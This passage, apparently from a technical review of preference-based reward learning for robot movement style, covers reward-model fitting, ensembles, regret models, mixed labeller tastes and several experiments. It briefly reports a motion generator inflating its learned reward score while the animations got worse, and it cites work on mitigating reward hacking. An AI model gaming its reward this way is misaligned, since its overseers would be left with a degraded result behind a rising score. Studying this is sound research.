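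A larger gap in fitted reward doesn't always mean a stronger preference. If labellers choose A over B 73% of the time, the fitted gap is 1. If another group chooses A 95% of the time, the gap is 2.9, but its members may just be paying closer attention. The gap can also be large because the difference between the clips is easy to see, even if it isn't important. For example, a twisted ankle that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a subtle difference in rhythm that the labellers care about more.

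Inconsistent answers contain information that consistent ones lack. For example, a risky flip might land beautifully half the time and crash the other half. If a crash has a reward of -1 and a safe hop has a reward of 0, the flip is worth attempting when a beautiful landing is worth more than 1. A labeller who never made a mistake would rank the landing first, the hop second and the crash last whether the landing was worth 0.9 or 1.1, so the labels would be the same even though the best policy would be different. Knox and colleagues use a similar example, with larger numbers, to prove that noiseless comparisons of total reward may not be enough to find the best policy.

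Under the logistic formula, labellers would choose the landing over the hop 71% of the time if it was worth 0.9, and 75% of the time if it was worth 1.1. We could in principle infer the size of the reward from that difference, but detecting it with any confidence would take about 500 answers to the same question, and the whole backflip took only 900 comparisons. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the labellers' errors. If people err differently from what the formula assumes, the fitted sizes will be wrong even with unlimited data.

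Synthetic labels have the opposite weakness, because the program that produces them always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a pair of clips with rewards of 10 and 11 gets the same label as a pair with rewards of 10 and 100. The reward model can learn that the second gap is larger only if its training data happens to include pairs with rewards in between.

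The comparisons don't determine the reward's constant or scale, so the researchers chose both. Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to an average of zero and rescaled them to a standard deviation of 1 for the robots and 0.05 for the games. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they found by trial, and repeated the adjustment every 100,000 steps. They report that reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of the reward, so a reward model whose output kept growing could have made training unstable. Rescaling preserves the order of the clips, but a gap of 1 in the rescaled reward no longer corresponds to a 73% chance that a person chooses the clip with the higher reward.

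### Fitting a few hundred labels without memorising them

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used reward networks that were small by today's standards but large for the amount of data. For the robots, they used two hidden layers of 64 units each. There are 4,096 connections between those two layers alone, and each robot task had only 700 human labels. For the games, they used four convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, with 16 filters each, followed by a layer of 64 units and a single output.

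A network of this size can learn the quirks of particular clips instead of what the labellers liked about them. The training schedule increases this risk by reusing the same labels many times. Ibarz and colleagues typically started with 500 labels and fitted the reward model on 50,000 batches of 16 pairs before the main training began, which is about 1,600 passes over the labels.

The loss can also drive the rewards to grow without limit. If the rewards rank every chosen clip above its rival, multiplying them all by ten lowers the loss further. The usual remedy is L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared network weights. Larger weights then lower the total loss only if they improve the predictions enough to outweigh the added penalty.

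Too strong a penalty would flatten the reward, so Christiano and colleagues adjusted the penalty during training. They held out 1/e of the labels (about 37%) as a validation set and kept the loss on these between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training labels. With a training loss of 0.40, for example, the validation loss should be between 0.44 and 0.60. A higher validation loss suggests that the network is memorising the training labels, and a lower one suggests that it could fit them more closely.

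Ibarz and colleagues start the penalty's coefficient at 0.0001. They raise it by 0.1% at each learning step while the validation loss is too high, which doubles it in about 700 steps, and lower it at the same rate while the validation loss is too close to the training loss.

For the games, both groups also used dropout, which switches off parts of the network at random so that it can't rely on any one of them. Ibarz and colleagues also added random noise to the screen images and used a second penalty on large predicted rewards.

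The last safeguard is an ensemble, the set of three reward models that Christiano and colleagues also used to choose pairs. To make the resampled data for one model from 700 labels, a program draws a label at random 700 times, putting it back each time. Some labels turn up two or three times, and about 37% don't turn up at all. The validation set is the same fraction of the data, so the researchers probably validated each model on the labels that its draw had missed.

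The three networks learn from different mixtures of the labels, so a quirk in one may be absent from the other two. Christiano and colleagues normalised each network's rewards separately before averaging them. Otherwise, a network whose rewards were on a larger scale would have dominated the average.

It isn't clear how much the ensemble contributes to the fit. Christiano and colleagues found their changes to the basic method helpful in early experiments. But Ibarz and colleagues used a single network with the other safeguards and still fitted the synthetic labels well in most games.

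### A Gaussian alternative

In the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1 between two clips means a 73% chance that a person chooses the higher-scoring one, even if the estimates vary widely across the networks in the ensemble. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, include that variation in the formula. They were training a small drone to fly loops and used an ensemble of five networks, each with two layers of 256 units.

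For each step, a program calculates the mean and the standard deviation of the five predicted rewards. It treats the step's reward as a draw from a bell curve with that centre and width. Adding up the steps gives another bell curve for the whole clip. Its centre, `M`, is the sum of the step means, and its width, `S`, is the square root of the sum of the squared step deviations. The probability of choosing A is then the probability that a draw from A's curve exceeds a draw from B's:

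`P(A over B) = Phi((M(A) - M(B)) / sqrt(S(A)^2 + S(B)^2))`

`Phi(x)` is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x, so `Phi(0)` is 0.5 and `Phi(1)` is 0.841. The numerator is the same gap as before, and the denominator is the combined uncertainty about the two clips. The cross-entropy loss stays the same.

The table shows the result for the earlier example, with a gap of 1, and for two nearly equal clips, with a gap of 0.05:

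| Combined uncertainty | Gap of 1 | Gap of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.579 | 0.504 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.520 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.691 |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Bradley-Terry, at any uncertainty | 0.731 | 0.512 |

When the networks disagree, the formula gives each of two nearly equal clips about a 50% chance of being chosen. Merk and colleagues wanted this because people's choices between similar flights are unreliable. But when the networks agree closely, the formula predicts that the labeller will nearly always choose the clip with the slightly higher mean. The Bradley-Terry model gives that clip a 51% chance however much the networks disagree. The formula gives a 50% chance at every level of uncertainty only when the means are exactly equal.

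The Gaussian formula thus uses disagreement between networks to measure human indecision, which is a different thing. Five networks might agree perfectly that two loops are almost equally attractive, and a person would still find it hard to choose between them. More labels should reduce the networks' disagreement, but they won't make the choice easier for the person.

Merk and colleagues prevent the worst of this by adding a second term to the loss, which penalises the ensemble when its average standard deviation per step moves away from a target of 0.05. They explain that without this term the networks can collapse to nearly identical predictions. Before each refitting, they also test every network on the newest labels and restart the worst one with fresh weights, which keeps the ensemble varied. The researchers therefore largely set the average uncertainty themselves, while the labels and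 restarts influence which steps are more uncertain than others.

The calculation also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. With a deviation of 0.05 at each of 60 steps, a clip's total has a deviation of 0.39, and a gap of 1 between two such clips gives a probability of 0.97. But neighbouring steps look much alike, so a network that overrates one will probably overrate the next. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the deviation would be 3.0 and the probability only 0.59. The true figure is probably in between, so the formula tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 when comparing whole clips. In the drone simulation, switching to the new loss alone raised the average score from 239 to 281, a difference well within the scatter of the three runs.

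## Where the choice model departs from how people judge style

The Bradley-Terry and Gaussian formulas both compare clips by summing a reward for each step, but people also respond to features of a movement that a sum leaves out, such as when a stumble occurs. Suppose two 30-step clips of a robot both have 25 good steps worth 0.1 each and a five-step stumble worth -0.3 per step. One clip starts with the stumble and the other ends with it. Both total 1.0, so the formulas predict an even split, though a viewer may well rate the clip that ends with the stumble lower.

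Timing and repetition cause similar problems. The inputs for a single step don't show whether the robot has already flipped once since leaving the ground, or how long it paused before jumping. A third identical arm wave also earns as much reward as the first, even if the viewer is tired of it by then.

### Models that read the whole clip

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the plain sum with a weighted one:

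`W(A) = w1*r1 + w2*r2 + ... + wk*rk`

Each reward `r` now depends on the clip up to that step, and each weight `w` depends on the entire clip. The weights add up to 1. `W(A)` and `W(B)` replace the plain totals in the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss stays the same.

If the model puts half the weight on the last five steps and spreads the other half evenly over the earlier steps, the clip that ends with the stumble scores -0.10 and the one that shows a recovery from it scores 0.06.

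The network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and it learns the weights from the comparisons alone. Kim and colleagues expected some moments to matter more than others because of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on how strongly people respond to remarkable moments. In their plots for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, the weights peaked when the robot turned towards the goal and, in a failed attempt, when it flipped over.

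However, policy training does not use the weights. It aims to maximize the unweighted sum of the step rewards `r`, each calculated from recent steps. An ending that counted heavily when the reward was fitted may therefore count for much less when the policy is trained. Kim and colleagues leave using the weights in reinforcement learning to future work.

They tested the model on 100 to 1,000 comparisons per task, which they labelled themselves. The policies learned from fixed recordings of behaviour instead of practising. The table gives average scores. For the maze, hopping and walking, a score of 100 is the level of an expert policy. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

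| Task | Each step alone | History, equal weights | History, learned weights | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The gain is large in the maze, where the robot's heading matters, and small for the arm. In hopping and walking, most of the gain over the step-by-step model comes from a single set of Hopper recordings, on which the score rose from 11.6 to 84.5. The model with equal weights also used an older type of network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the learned weights.

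These scores measure success at a task. A test on Hopper came closer to testing style. Kim and colleagues used 300 comparisons to train it to flip twice in each jump, which requires a reward that counts the flips. Videos on their project page show it landing stably, while a policy trained with a step-by-step reward from the same comparisons struggles to land. The evidence is limited to these videos, without scores from independent viewers.

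The human labels also often disagreed with the synthetic ones. In the maze, a person could see that a robot was heading the right way, but the labelling program only added up step rewards. On some of the easier tasks, the step-by-step model did better with synthetic labels than with human ones. A test that uses only synthetic labels can therefore overstate how well a step-by-step model would do with human labels.

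Some researchers build other habits of judgment into their synthetic labels. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) includes noisy labels that discount earlier steps. With a discount of 0.9, for example, a step ten places before the end counts about a third as much as the last one. This weighting is an assumption about how people watch clips and was not derived from their choices.

Later work with other labellers supports reading the whole clip. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used labels from 100 crowd workers for its walking and maze tasks. PrefMMT, a transformer that reads whole clips, averaged 77.4 on six sets of walking and running data, compared with 60.7 for a step-by-step model. In a large maze, PrefMMT scored 36.8 and the step-by-step model 6.4. The step-by-step model came first on only one of 13 tasks, closing a window with a robot arm, and its lead there was within the variation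 between runs. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this movement follows such a fixed pattern that its history adds nothing.

### Judging a clip against what was possible

A model can take the whole clip as input and still rest on the assumption that people judge only what happens in it. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available.

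Write `V` for the most reward that a robot could still collect from a given situation. If chance plays no part, the regret of clip A is:

`regret(A) = V(start) - (R(A) + V(end))`

The robot could have collected `V(start)`. It actually collected `R(A)` and ended in a situation from which it can still collect `V(end)`. Regret is zero if it did as well as possible and positive otherwise. The clip with less regret is more likely to win:

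`P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(regret(B) - regret(A))))`

Suppose a robot can still collect a reward of 5 from a steady stance, 4 when it is off balance but can recover, and 1 once it is toppling. In clip A, it starts steady, does a pretty spin and ends toppling. In clip B, it starts off balance and recovers with an ugly lurch.

| | Clip A: pretty spin | Clip B: ugly save |
|---|---|---|
| V(start) | 5 | 4 |
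| Total reward in the clip | 1 | -1 |
| V(end) | 1 | 5 |
| Regret | 3 | 0 |

Clip A's total is 2 higher, so the standard formula gives it an 88% chance of being chosen. The regret formula gives clip B a 95% chance. Both predictions are reasonable, because a viewer asked which clip looks better may pick the spin, while one asked which robot moves better may pick the save. The 2017 contractors were told to judge only what they saw, which is some reason to expect their choices to fit the standard formula.

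When chance plays a part, regret depends on the expected outcome of each action, so a reckless flip still has regret even if it lands well. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, and that their training or the labelling interface can influence which they judge.

To compare the two models, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge short routes of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost a dollar or two, and the grid also had coins that earned money and roadblocks to avoid. Participants learned these amounts by driving the van themselves, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of routes. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 preferences from 50 people remained.

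The regret model predicted these choices better. Its average loss on held-out choices was 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the sum and 0.69 for guessing. A model that gave every recorded choice a 57% chance would have a loss of 0.57, while a loss of 0.62 corresponds to a 54% chance. The improvement is real but modest, and both models left much of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

The choice of model mattered more when a policy was learned from few labels. When Knox and colleagues split the data into sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the sum model. With several hundred preferences or more, both models always produced it. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the sum model, which did worse than random driving without them.

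The study is good evidence about a task whose goal everyone had learned in dollars, but it didn't test taste. For style, the regret model also requires labellers to recognise the best movement available, which is hard because few people know how gracefully a one-legged robot could land. Labellers may be comparing the robot with a human gymnast instead.

Regret is also harder to fit. Each adjustment to the reward changes which behaviour is best, and therefore changes every value of `V`. Knox and colleagues estimated `V` from a set of policies prepared in advance, so they did not have to solve the task again after each adjustment. This was practical on a small grid, but it is much harder for a robot with many joints.

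Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses regret to generate its synthetic labels because Knox and colleagues found it closer to human choices. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people consider what is likely to follow a clip but need only understand how the current policy behaves. That seems more realistic to expect of someone who has watched the same robot for an hour.

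### When an advantage passes for a reward

If people choose by regret, most reward models have been fitted with the wrong formula, yet many of them work. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*. An action's *advantage* is 0 if it is the best action available, and otherwise it is minus the amount of reward the action gives up. A clip's regret is the sum of its actions' advantages with the sign reversed.

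If the choices follow regret, the values that the standard program fits for each step estimate advantages, and the program then uses them as rewards to train the policy.

Using exact advantages as the reward does no harm. In every situation, the best actions score 0 and all others score less, so a policy reaches the highest possible total, 0, only by taking a best action every time. Training can also be faster, because the score at each step immediately shows whether the action was good. In simulated grids, a standard learning algorithm needed less training with the learned advantages than with the true reward.

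Errors in estimated advantages add up when a movement repeats. Suppose a robot returns to the same posture after a 20-step hop. If the estimates are 0.01 too high at every step, perfect hopping gains 0.2 per hop instead of zero, so the policy does best by never finishing. Estimates that are too low make the policy end the episode early, just as a reward does when its constant is too low.

The researchers checked this in 1,080 runs on small grids with synthetic labels. They compared a policy trained on the estimates as rewards with one that took the highest-scoring action at every step. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the sign of the highest-scoring loop's total correctly predicted which policy did better.

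Extending clips past the end of an episode with steps that have zero reward partly corrects this, because it gives the program a zero point for measuring reward. This brought the best action's estimated advantage closer to 0 but did not remove the bias. Like the undetermined constant, the bias matters less when all episodes have the same length.

### When labellers have different tastes

The sum and regret models both fit one reward to everyone's choices. Suppose 60% of labellers firmly prefer a bouncy walk and 40% firmly prefer a calm one. The Bradley-Terry model reproduces this split with a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the bouncy walk. It would fit the same gap if every labeller were undecided and chose the bouncy walk 60% of the time, so firm disagreement between labellers and a mild preference shared by all of them produce the same reward.

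Training on this reward pushes a policy to satisfy only the majority. If a bouncy clip earns 0.41 more than a calm one, the policy gets the highest total by always walking bouncily, and the minority never gets the walk it prefers. If the split were 51 to 49, the gap would be only 0.04, but the best policy would be the same.

The comparisons don't record how strongly the minority dislikes the winning style. If 60% of labellers like a bouncy walk and 40% dislike it, a slightly springy walk might be acceptable to everyone. But the 60% would still choose the bouncy walk over it, so the compromise would lose.

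Three tastes can leave a group with no favourite at all. Suppose the labellers form three equal groups with these rankings:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Bouncy | Calm | Stiff |
| Two | Calm | Stiff | Bouncy |
| Three | Stiff | Bouncy | Calm |

If two-thirds of labellers prefer a bouncy walk to a calm one, two-thirds prefer calm to stiff, and two-thirds prefer stiff to bouncy, no single score can represent their preferences. Bouncy would have to score higher than calm, calm higher than stiff, and stiff higher than bouncy. If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three walks the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

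One person's choices can also form a cycle, for example if bounce stands out in one pair and rhythm in the next. The regret model can't represent a cycle either, because it also places every clip on a single scale.

### Separate rewards for separate tastes

A *mixture model* assumes that the labellers belong to hidden groups, each with its own reward. If the reward gap is 3 in favour of bouncy for 60% of people and 3 in favour of calm for the rest, the model predicts that 59% of answers will favour bouncy. That is almost the same as the single lean, so the program needs several answers from each person, and a record of who gave them, to detect the two groups. A mixture can also reproduce the three-way cycle, even though each group's own ranking is consistent.

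Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use such groups to train a small set of policies. Each user labels single clips as good or bad, so these labels are not comparisons. The program first learns to represent the robot's movement from everyone's clips, without using the labels. It then alternates between two steps:

- It assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains that user's labels.
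- It refits each group's reward, mainly to its own members' labels but with a small weight on everyone else's, so that a very small group doesn't simply memorise its few labels.

The researchers then train one policy for each group. Their intended uses include products such as powered exoskeletons, which are regulated medical devices in the United States. Checking a separate policy for every user would be a heavy burden, and each user provides only a few labels. The manufacturer therefore decides how many groups to have. In simulated locomotion with sparse, noisy labels, the researchers report that their policies served users better overall than one shared policy or a separate policy for each person. A minority too small to have its own group would still have to share a policy with people who prefer a different style of walking.

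Yuan and colleagues use a different kind of mixture, in which a small network decides how to blend four reward functions based on the clip. Its average score on the walking and running data was 84.3, compared with 77.4 for the same design with one reward function. The two designs scored about the same when the labels came from ten people, and the gap grew as the number of people increased to 100. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the four functions capture different criteria, such as stability and forward progress.

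But the blend depends on the clip, not on who is judging it. If 60 people choose the bouncy clip and 40 choose the calm one, the model still gives a single prediction for that pair. The scores also measure how well the robots achieved the standard goals. They show that the mixture handles conflicting labels better, but not that people with different tastes got the movement they preferred.

A per-person model includes the labeller in its input. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method of this kind, which infers a hidden description of a user from a few labels and adjusts the reward to match. This suits a robot with one owner, but a robot shared by several people still needs a way to trade off their wishes.

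LEMUR itself is a multi-objective method. It fits a separate reward model to each labeller's choices and trains several policies, each on a different blend:

`reward = w * r1 + (1 - w) * r2`

Here `r1` and `r2` are the two labellers' learned rewards, and `w` is between 0 and 1. A policy with `w` near 1 mostly follows the first labeller's taste. The people who will use the robot choose `w`, which they can do by comparing the resulting policies and picking one.

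Adikari and colleagues tried this with two human labellers and the simulated Cheetah. They told one labeller to prefer fast forward running and the other to prefer calm, low-effort movement. Each made 200 comparisons of 50-step clips, in eight sessions that took less than 30 minutes in total. A policy trained only on the first labeller's choices took long, bounding strides, while one trained only on the second's moved in a low crouch and covered less ground. LEMUR produced a set of policies, including one that the researchers describe as balanced between the two.

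The labellers were co-authors of the paper, and they were following opposed instructions, not their own tastes. The results are images of the gaits, without scores or judgments from independent viewers. The experiment shows that a modest number of human comparisons can produce visibly different gaits, but not that the balanced gait would please two people who really disagreed.

In the tests with synthetic labels, fitting one reward model to both labellers' pooled choices failed to make progress, and so did training one policy on the average of their separate rewards. Part of LEMUR's advantage comes from the scoring, which used the best result for each labeller from a set of policies, while the pooled and averaged methods had only one policy each. Compared with a rival method that also trained six policies, LEMUR covered a clearly wider range of trade-offs on Hopper and about the same range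 on the other three tasks.

### Combining written style rewards

Designers can also write the style rewards by hand and let people choose only the weights. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated humanoid robots, with five rewards that cover energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. Nobody compares clips, so people express their taste only through the five weights. A single policy takes the weights as an input, so a user can change the robot's style without retraining the policy. But this brings back the original difficulty of writing a formula for style. The five rewards leave out rhythm, for example, so someone who cares about it has no weight to increase.

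Huang and colleagues wanted to know at what point in training to combine the rewards. The simplest way is to multiply each reward by its weight and add them up at every step. The program can instead estimate a separate advantage for each style and combine those, or wait until it has turned each advantage into its own training loss. The researchers then raised one weight at a time and measured how much that style's reward rose and how much the other four changed. They used two simulation systems, ProtoMotions and MimicKit:

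| What the program combines | ProtoMotions: chosen style | ProtoMotions: other styles | MimicKit: chosen style | MimicKit: other styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.510 | 0.402 |
| Advantages | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.485 | 0.350 |
| Losses | 0.225 | 0.112 | 0.500 | 0.352 |

In both ProtoMotions and MimicKit, combining the rewards early disturbed the other styles more than combining them later. In ProtoMotions, early combination also made the chosen style about twice as responsive and nearly doubled the reward for walking in the right direction at the right speed. In MimicKit those benefits were slight, and combining later gave a wider range of trade-offs. A user who turned up the arm swing in ProtoMotions would see the biggest change with early combination, but also more unwanted changes in things like step width.

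## What learned rewards capture in movement

Researchers test learned rewards in two ways. In some experiments they already know the reward, such as how fast a robot runs. Labellers pick the faster of two robots, and the researchers check the trained robot against the simulator's score. In other experiments the labellers want something that no score records, such as a graceful loop or a cheerful walk, so the researchers have to ask people what they think of the result. The choice of people matters, because someone who has spent an hour steering a robot towards their own taste can say whether it matches that taste, but not whether anyone else would like it.

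### Recovering a known reward

All the benchmark tests that Christiano and colleagues ran in 2017 used known rewards. On the simulated robots, training with 700 human comparisons per task worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. The researchers also tried 350, 700 and 1,400 synthetic labels, and with 1,400 the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. They attributed this to the fitted reward, which is also higher for behaviour that usually leads to a high reward later, so the policy gets useful guidance sooner. However, training on a learned reward was less stable, and the results varied more from run to run.

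Human labels sometimes had the same advantage. With the Ant, the contractors preferred clips in which it stayed upright, and their labels worked better than synthetic ones. In the driving game Enduro, a policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the true score gives it little to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their choices beat the researchers' standard algorithm trained on the true score.

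The other Atari games, each with 5,500 human comparisons, gave mixed results. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or come close to training on the true score. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, policies trained on synthetic labels got near that level but took longer. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they improved a lot but never reached it. In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and they often did about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Each game had only one human-labelled run, so small differences mean little.

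These tests suit the method because the robots' true rewards are simple formulas of positions, distances and speeds, added up over the steps as the reward model's output is. A benchmark score can't show whether the reward model has captured a preference about timing or grace.

### One-legged running and keeping level with traffic

Besides the backflip, Christiano and colleagues trained two behaviours that had no reward to check against. The two-legged Cheetah learned to run forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons, which took less than an hour. In Enduro, a policy learned to drive level with other cars, instead of overtaking them, from about 1,300 comparisons and four million frames of play. The researchers kept the settings from the benchmark tests rather than tuning the method to either behaviour.

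A viewer can check both results by seeing whether the robot is on one leg and whether the car stays beside the others. The instructions for the driving task told labellers that the car should avoid both overtaking and being overtaken, and that an empty road was fine too. A program could have counted how often each happened. Christiano and colleagues instead report from observation that the car stayed almost exactly level with the others for a substantial part of each episode, but that changes in the background disrupted the policy.

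The authors provided the labels for both behaviours and offered videos as evidence. The videos are good evidence that people can use comparisons to teach a robot something new in about an hour. They are much weaker evidence about style, because no independent panel judged them and nobody compared this one-legged run with another. The Cheetah could have met the goal with an ugly one-legged run.

### A drone that learned loops from one person's choices

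Merk and colleagues took the method out of the simulator. They wanted a small drone to fly continuous powerloops, which are vertical circles with the drone upside down at the top. They also wrote a reward for the manoeuvre by hand, and it has three parts:

`reward = 0.5 * (speed along the circle) - 3 * (distance from the circle's plane) - (penalties for jerky commands)`

Speed counts only up to a maximum, so the drone gains nothing by flying faster than that. The formula has no separate term for the size or roundness of the loop.

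One person then compared clips from the simulator, each 1.25 seconds long. Of the 1,064 pairs that the program showed, the labeller answered "can't tell" to 64, and the program replaced them to reach 1,000 labels. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes. Merk and colleagues also worked out which clip in each pair had the higher total under the hand-written formula. The table sets those results against the labeller's answers:

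| Higher total under the formula | Labeller chose the first clip | Labeller chose the second clip | Labeller called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clip | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Second clip | 196 | 238 | 39 |

The labeller chose the clip with the higher total in 561 (323 + 238) of the 924 cases that remained after excluding 76 ties, or 60.7%. Two unrelated sets of choices with the same overall counts would match about half the time, so the formula predicted this person's choices only a little better than chance.

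Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses much of what an observer cares about, such as smoothness and timing, and that the low figure does not indicate poor labelling. They may be right, but the data are not enough to tell, because the program never showed the labeller the same pair twice to check how often their answers would change.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the labeller has a settled preference about every pair but gives the opposite answer at random in some fraction of cases. The settled preferences would then match the formula more often than the recorded answers do:

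| Random errors | Settled preferences that match the formula | Same answer if asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 100% |
| 10% | 63% | 82% |
| 30% | 77% | 58% |
| 39% | 100% | 52% |

The labeller could have a firm taste that differs from the formula in four cases out of ten, could want exactly what the formula measures but answer almost at random, or could be somewhere in between. Almost random answers are hard to believe, because the labels trained a policy that flew the loop. But a fairly high error rate is plausible, because the program deliberately included pairs on which its reward networks disagreed, and people may find those pairs hard too. Showing the labeller even 100 pairs a second time would have narrowed the range considerably.

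Merk and colleagues' explanation is that people judge a manoeuvre as a whole, in ways that are hard to break down into rewards for single steps. But their own reward model also assigns a reward to each step and adds them up, just as the hand-written formula does. If the labeller was responding to the timing of the whole loop, the learned reward would have lost much of that too.

In the study's headline result, Merk and colleagues report that their method reached 88.4% of the performance of a policy trained directly on the hand-written reward, compared with 55.2% for an earlier method. Both figures come from synthetic labels based on the hand-written formula, which the researchers also used to score the policies. The result is therefore another test of recovering a known reward rather than a measure of taste, and by the study's own count the formula is a poor guide to what the labeller liked.

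Even as a test of recovery, the comparison is uncertain. Over only three runs each, the new method averaged 382, the older one 239 and direct training 432, with standard deviations of 81, 158 and 191. These averages use the best score reached at any point during training, so they leave out any later decline. The effect of each change is also unclear. Adding a bonus for exploring uncertain behaviour lowered the score from 281 to 154, and then restarting the worst reward network raised it to 382.

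The policy trained on human choices has no comparable score because the researchers assumed there was no true reward to score it with. The labeller picked which saved version of the policy to use, and the researchers loaded it onto a real 220-gram quadrotor without further training. It flew continuous loops, which is an achievement because a policy that works in a simulator often fails on a physical machine. The policies trained on the formula and on synthetic labels, including the one from the earlier method, also flew loops on the real drone. The flights therefore show that all four policies worked outside the simulator, but not that the human choices produced a better-looking loop.

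Merk and colleagues then trained a vertical figure-of-eight, made of two powerloops, for which they wrote no formula. They kept every setting the same and used only human comparisons, and the real drone flew the manoeuvre. Like the one-legged run, this shows that comparisons can specify a new movement. The evidence for how it looks is a photograph. A next test could show new viewers the loop from the human-trained policy beside the loop from the hand-written reward, without saying which was which.

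### Predicting which animation people will choose

*Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* offers a stronger test because it used more labellers and held back some of their choices to check the predictions. Its reward model, MotionCritic, scores animated human figures. An annotation company recruited the ten labellers, five men and five women, who judged 73,040 animations of 60 frames (2.5 seconds) each. The researchers fitted the model to 46,740 comparisons and tested it on another 5,823.

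MotionCritic gives the whole animation one score, so it doesn't have to divide the judgment among single steps. In 85% of the held-out comparisons, it gave the higher score to the animation the labellers had chosen. The researchers ran the same test on older measures of motion quality. They also collected comparisons of animations from a second generator, FLAME, with a different person as judge. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each measure favoured the animation people chose. Guessing would score 50%.

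| Measure | Animations like those in training | FLAME animations |
|---|---|---|
| MotionCritic | 85.1 | 81.4 |
| Contact between body and ground | 71.8 | 69.8 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 65.5 | 65.8 |
| Acceleration | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| Joint error against a recording | 62.7 | 58.4 |
| MoBERT, an earlier learned measure | 49.4 | 52.4 |

The comparison gives MotionCritic an unfair advantage, because the researchers fitted it to choices by the same labellers about the same kind of animation and did not refit the older measures. Most of that advantage is absent in the FLAME column, where MotionCritic still leads by more than 11 points. It also still leads on new labellers, despite the drop to 80%.

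The older measures show what the labellers responded to. A rule about whether the feet touch the ground properly predicts about 70% of their choices, and measures of jerky movement predict about 65%. MotionCritic's score seems to include this information already, because training a small network to combine it with four of the older measures raised accuracy only from 84.96% to 85.17%.

Accuracy also depended on the action. It was 94% for walking and 92% for running, but 80% for turning a steering wheel and 78% for eating. This may be because a fault in a walk involves the whole body, while two ways of eating may differ only in hand movement.

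MotionCritic's scores are more reliable for ranking clips than as probabilities. When it ranked a pair correctly, the two scores differed by 4.8 on average, which corresponds to a 99% probability under the Bradley-Terry formula. When it was wrong, they differed by 1.8 on average, which still corresponds to 86%. Many of the errors were close calls, but the model was often overconfident.

The researchers also used the model to score 1,190 recordings of real people, which were not in its training data. They sorted the recordings into five groups by score and asked five new viewers to compare recordings from different groups. The viewers' rankings matched the scores well. The lowest group turned out to contain faulty recordings, so a model trained on people's choices could find flaws in data that animators treat as the standard of realism. In another test, viewers compared recordings with computer-generated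 versions of the same actions. They preferred the generated version in 62.5% of 120 pairs and the recording in 15.8%.

All this is strong evidence that a learned reward can predict which movements people find natural. But naturalness is only part of style. Because the guidelines focused on faults, a high score mostly means nothing looks wrong. A stiff but correct walk might score as well as an elegant one, and the dataset was not designed for distinguishing the two.

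### What happened when the score trained a generator

Predicting people's choices is easier than improving the movements they see. To test whether MotionCritic's score could improve movements, the researchers took MDM, a movement generator already trained for 350,000 steps, and trained it for up to 800 more with the score as part of the goal. MDM starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until a movement appears. During the extra training, the researchers stopped this process partway, had MDM predict the finished movement all at once, and adjusted it so that the prediction would score higher.

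Two safeguards limited the changes. A penalty discouraged the generator from moving far from its previous output, and the program stopped rewarding any animation whose score passed 12, roughly the highest score the recordings reached. Without the cap, the generator inflated the scores of a few movements, and the average score rose while the animations got worse overall.

Five student volunteers increasingly preferred the later stages of this training. They came from two universities and had backgrounds in computer science, engineering, arts and history. They had not supplied any labels and did not see the scores. Jittering, twisting and floating became much less common. Of the experiments described here, this one has the best evidence that training on a learned reward improved movement, as judged by people who had no part in building the reward.

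The other measurements are less reassuring towards the end. The table shows how the learned score changed, how often the animation matched the action that the generator had been told to produce, and how far the animations as a group were from the recordings (lower means closer):

| Extra training steps | Learned score | Match to requested action | Distance from recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1.64 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
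| 200 | 1.79 | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
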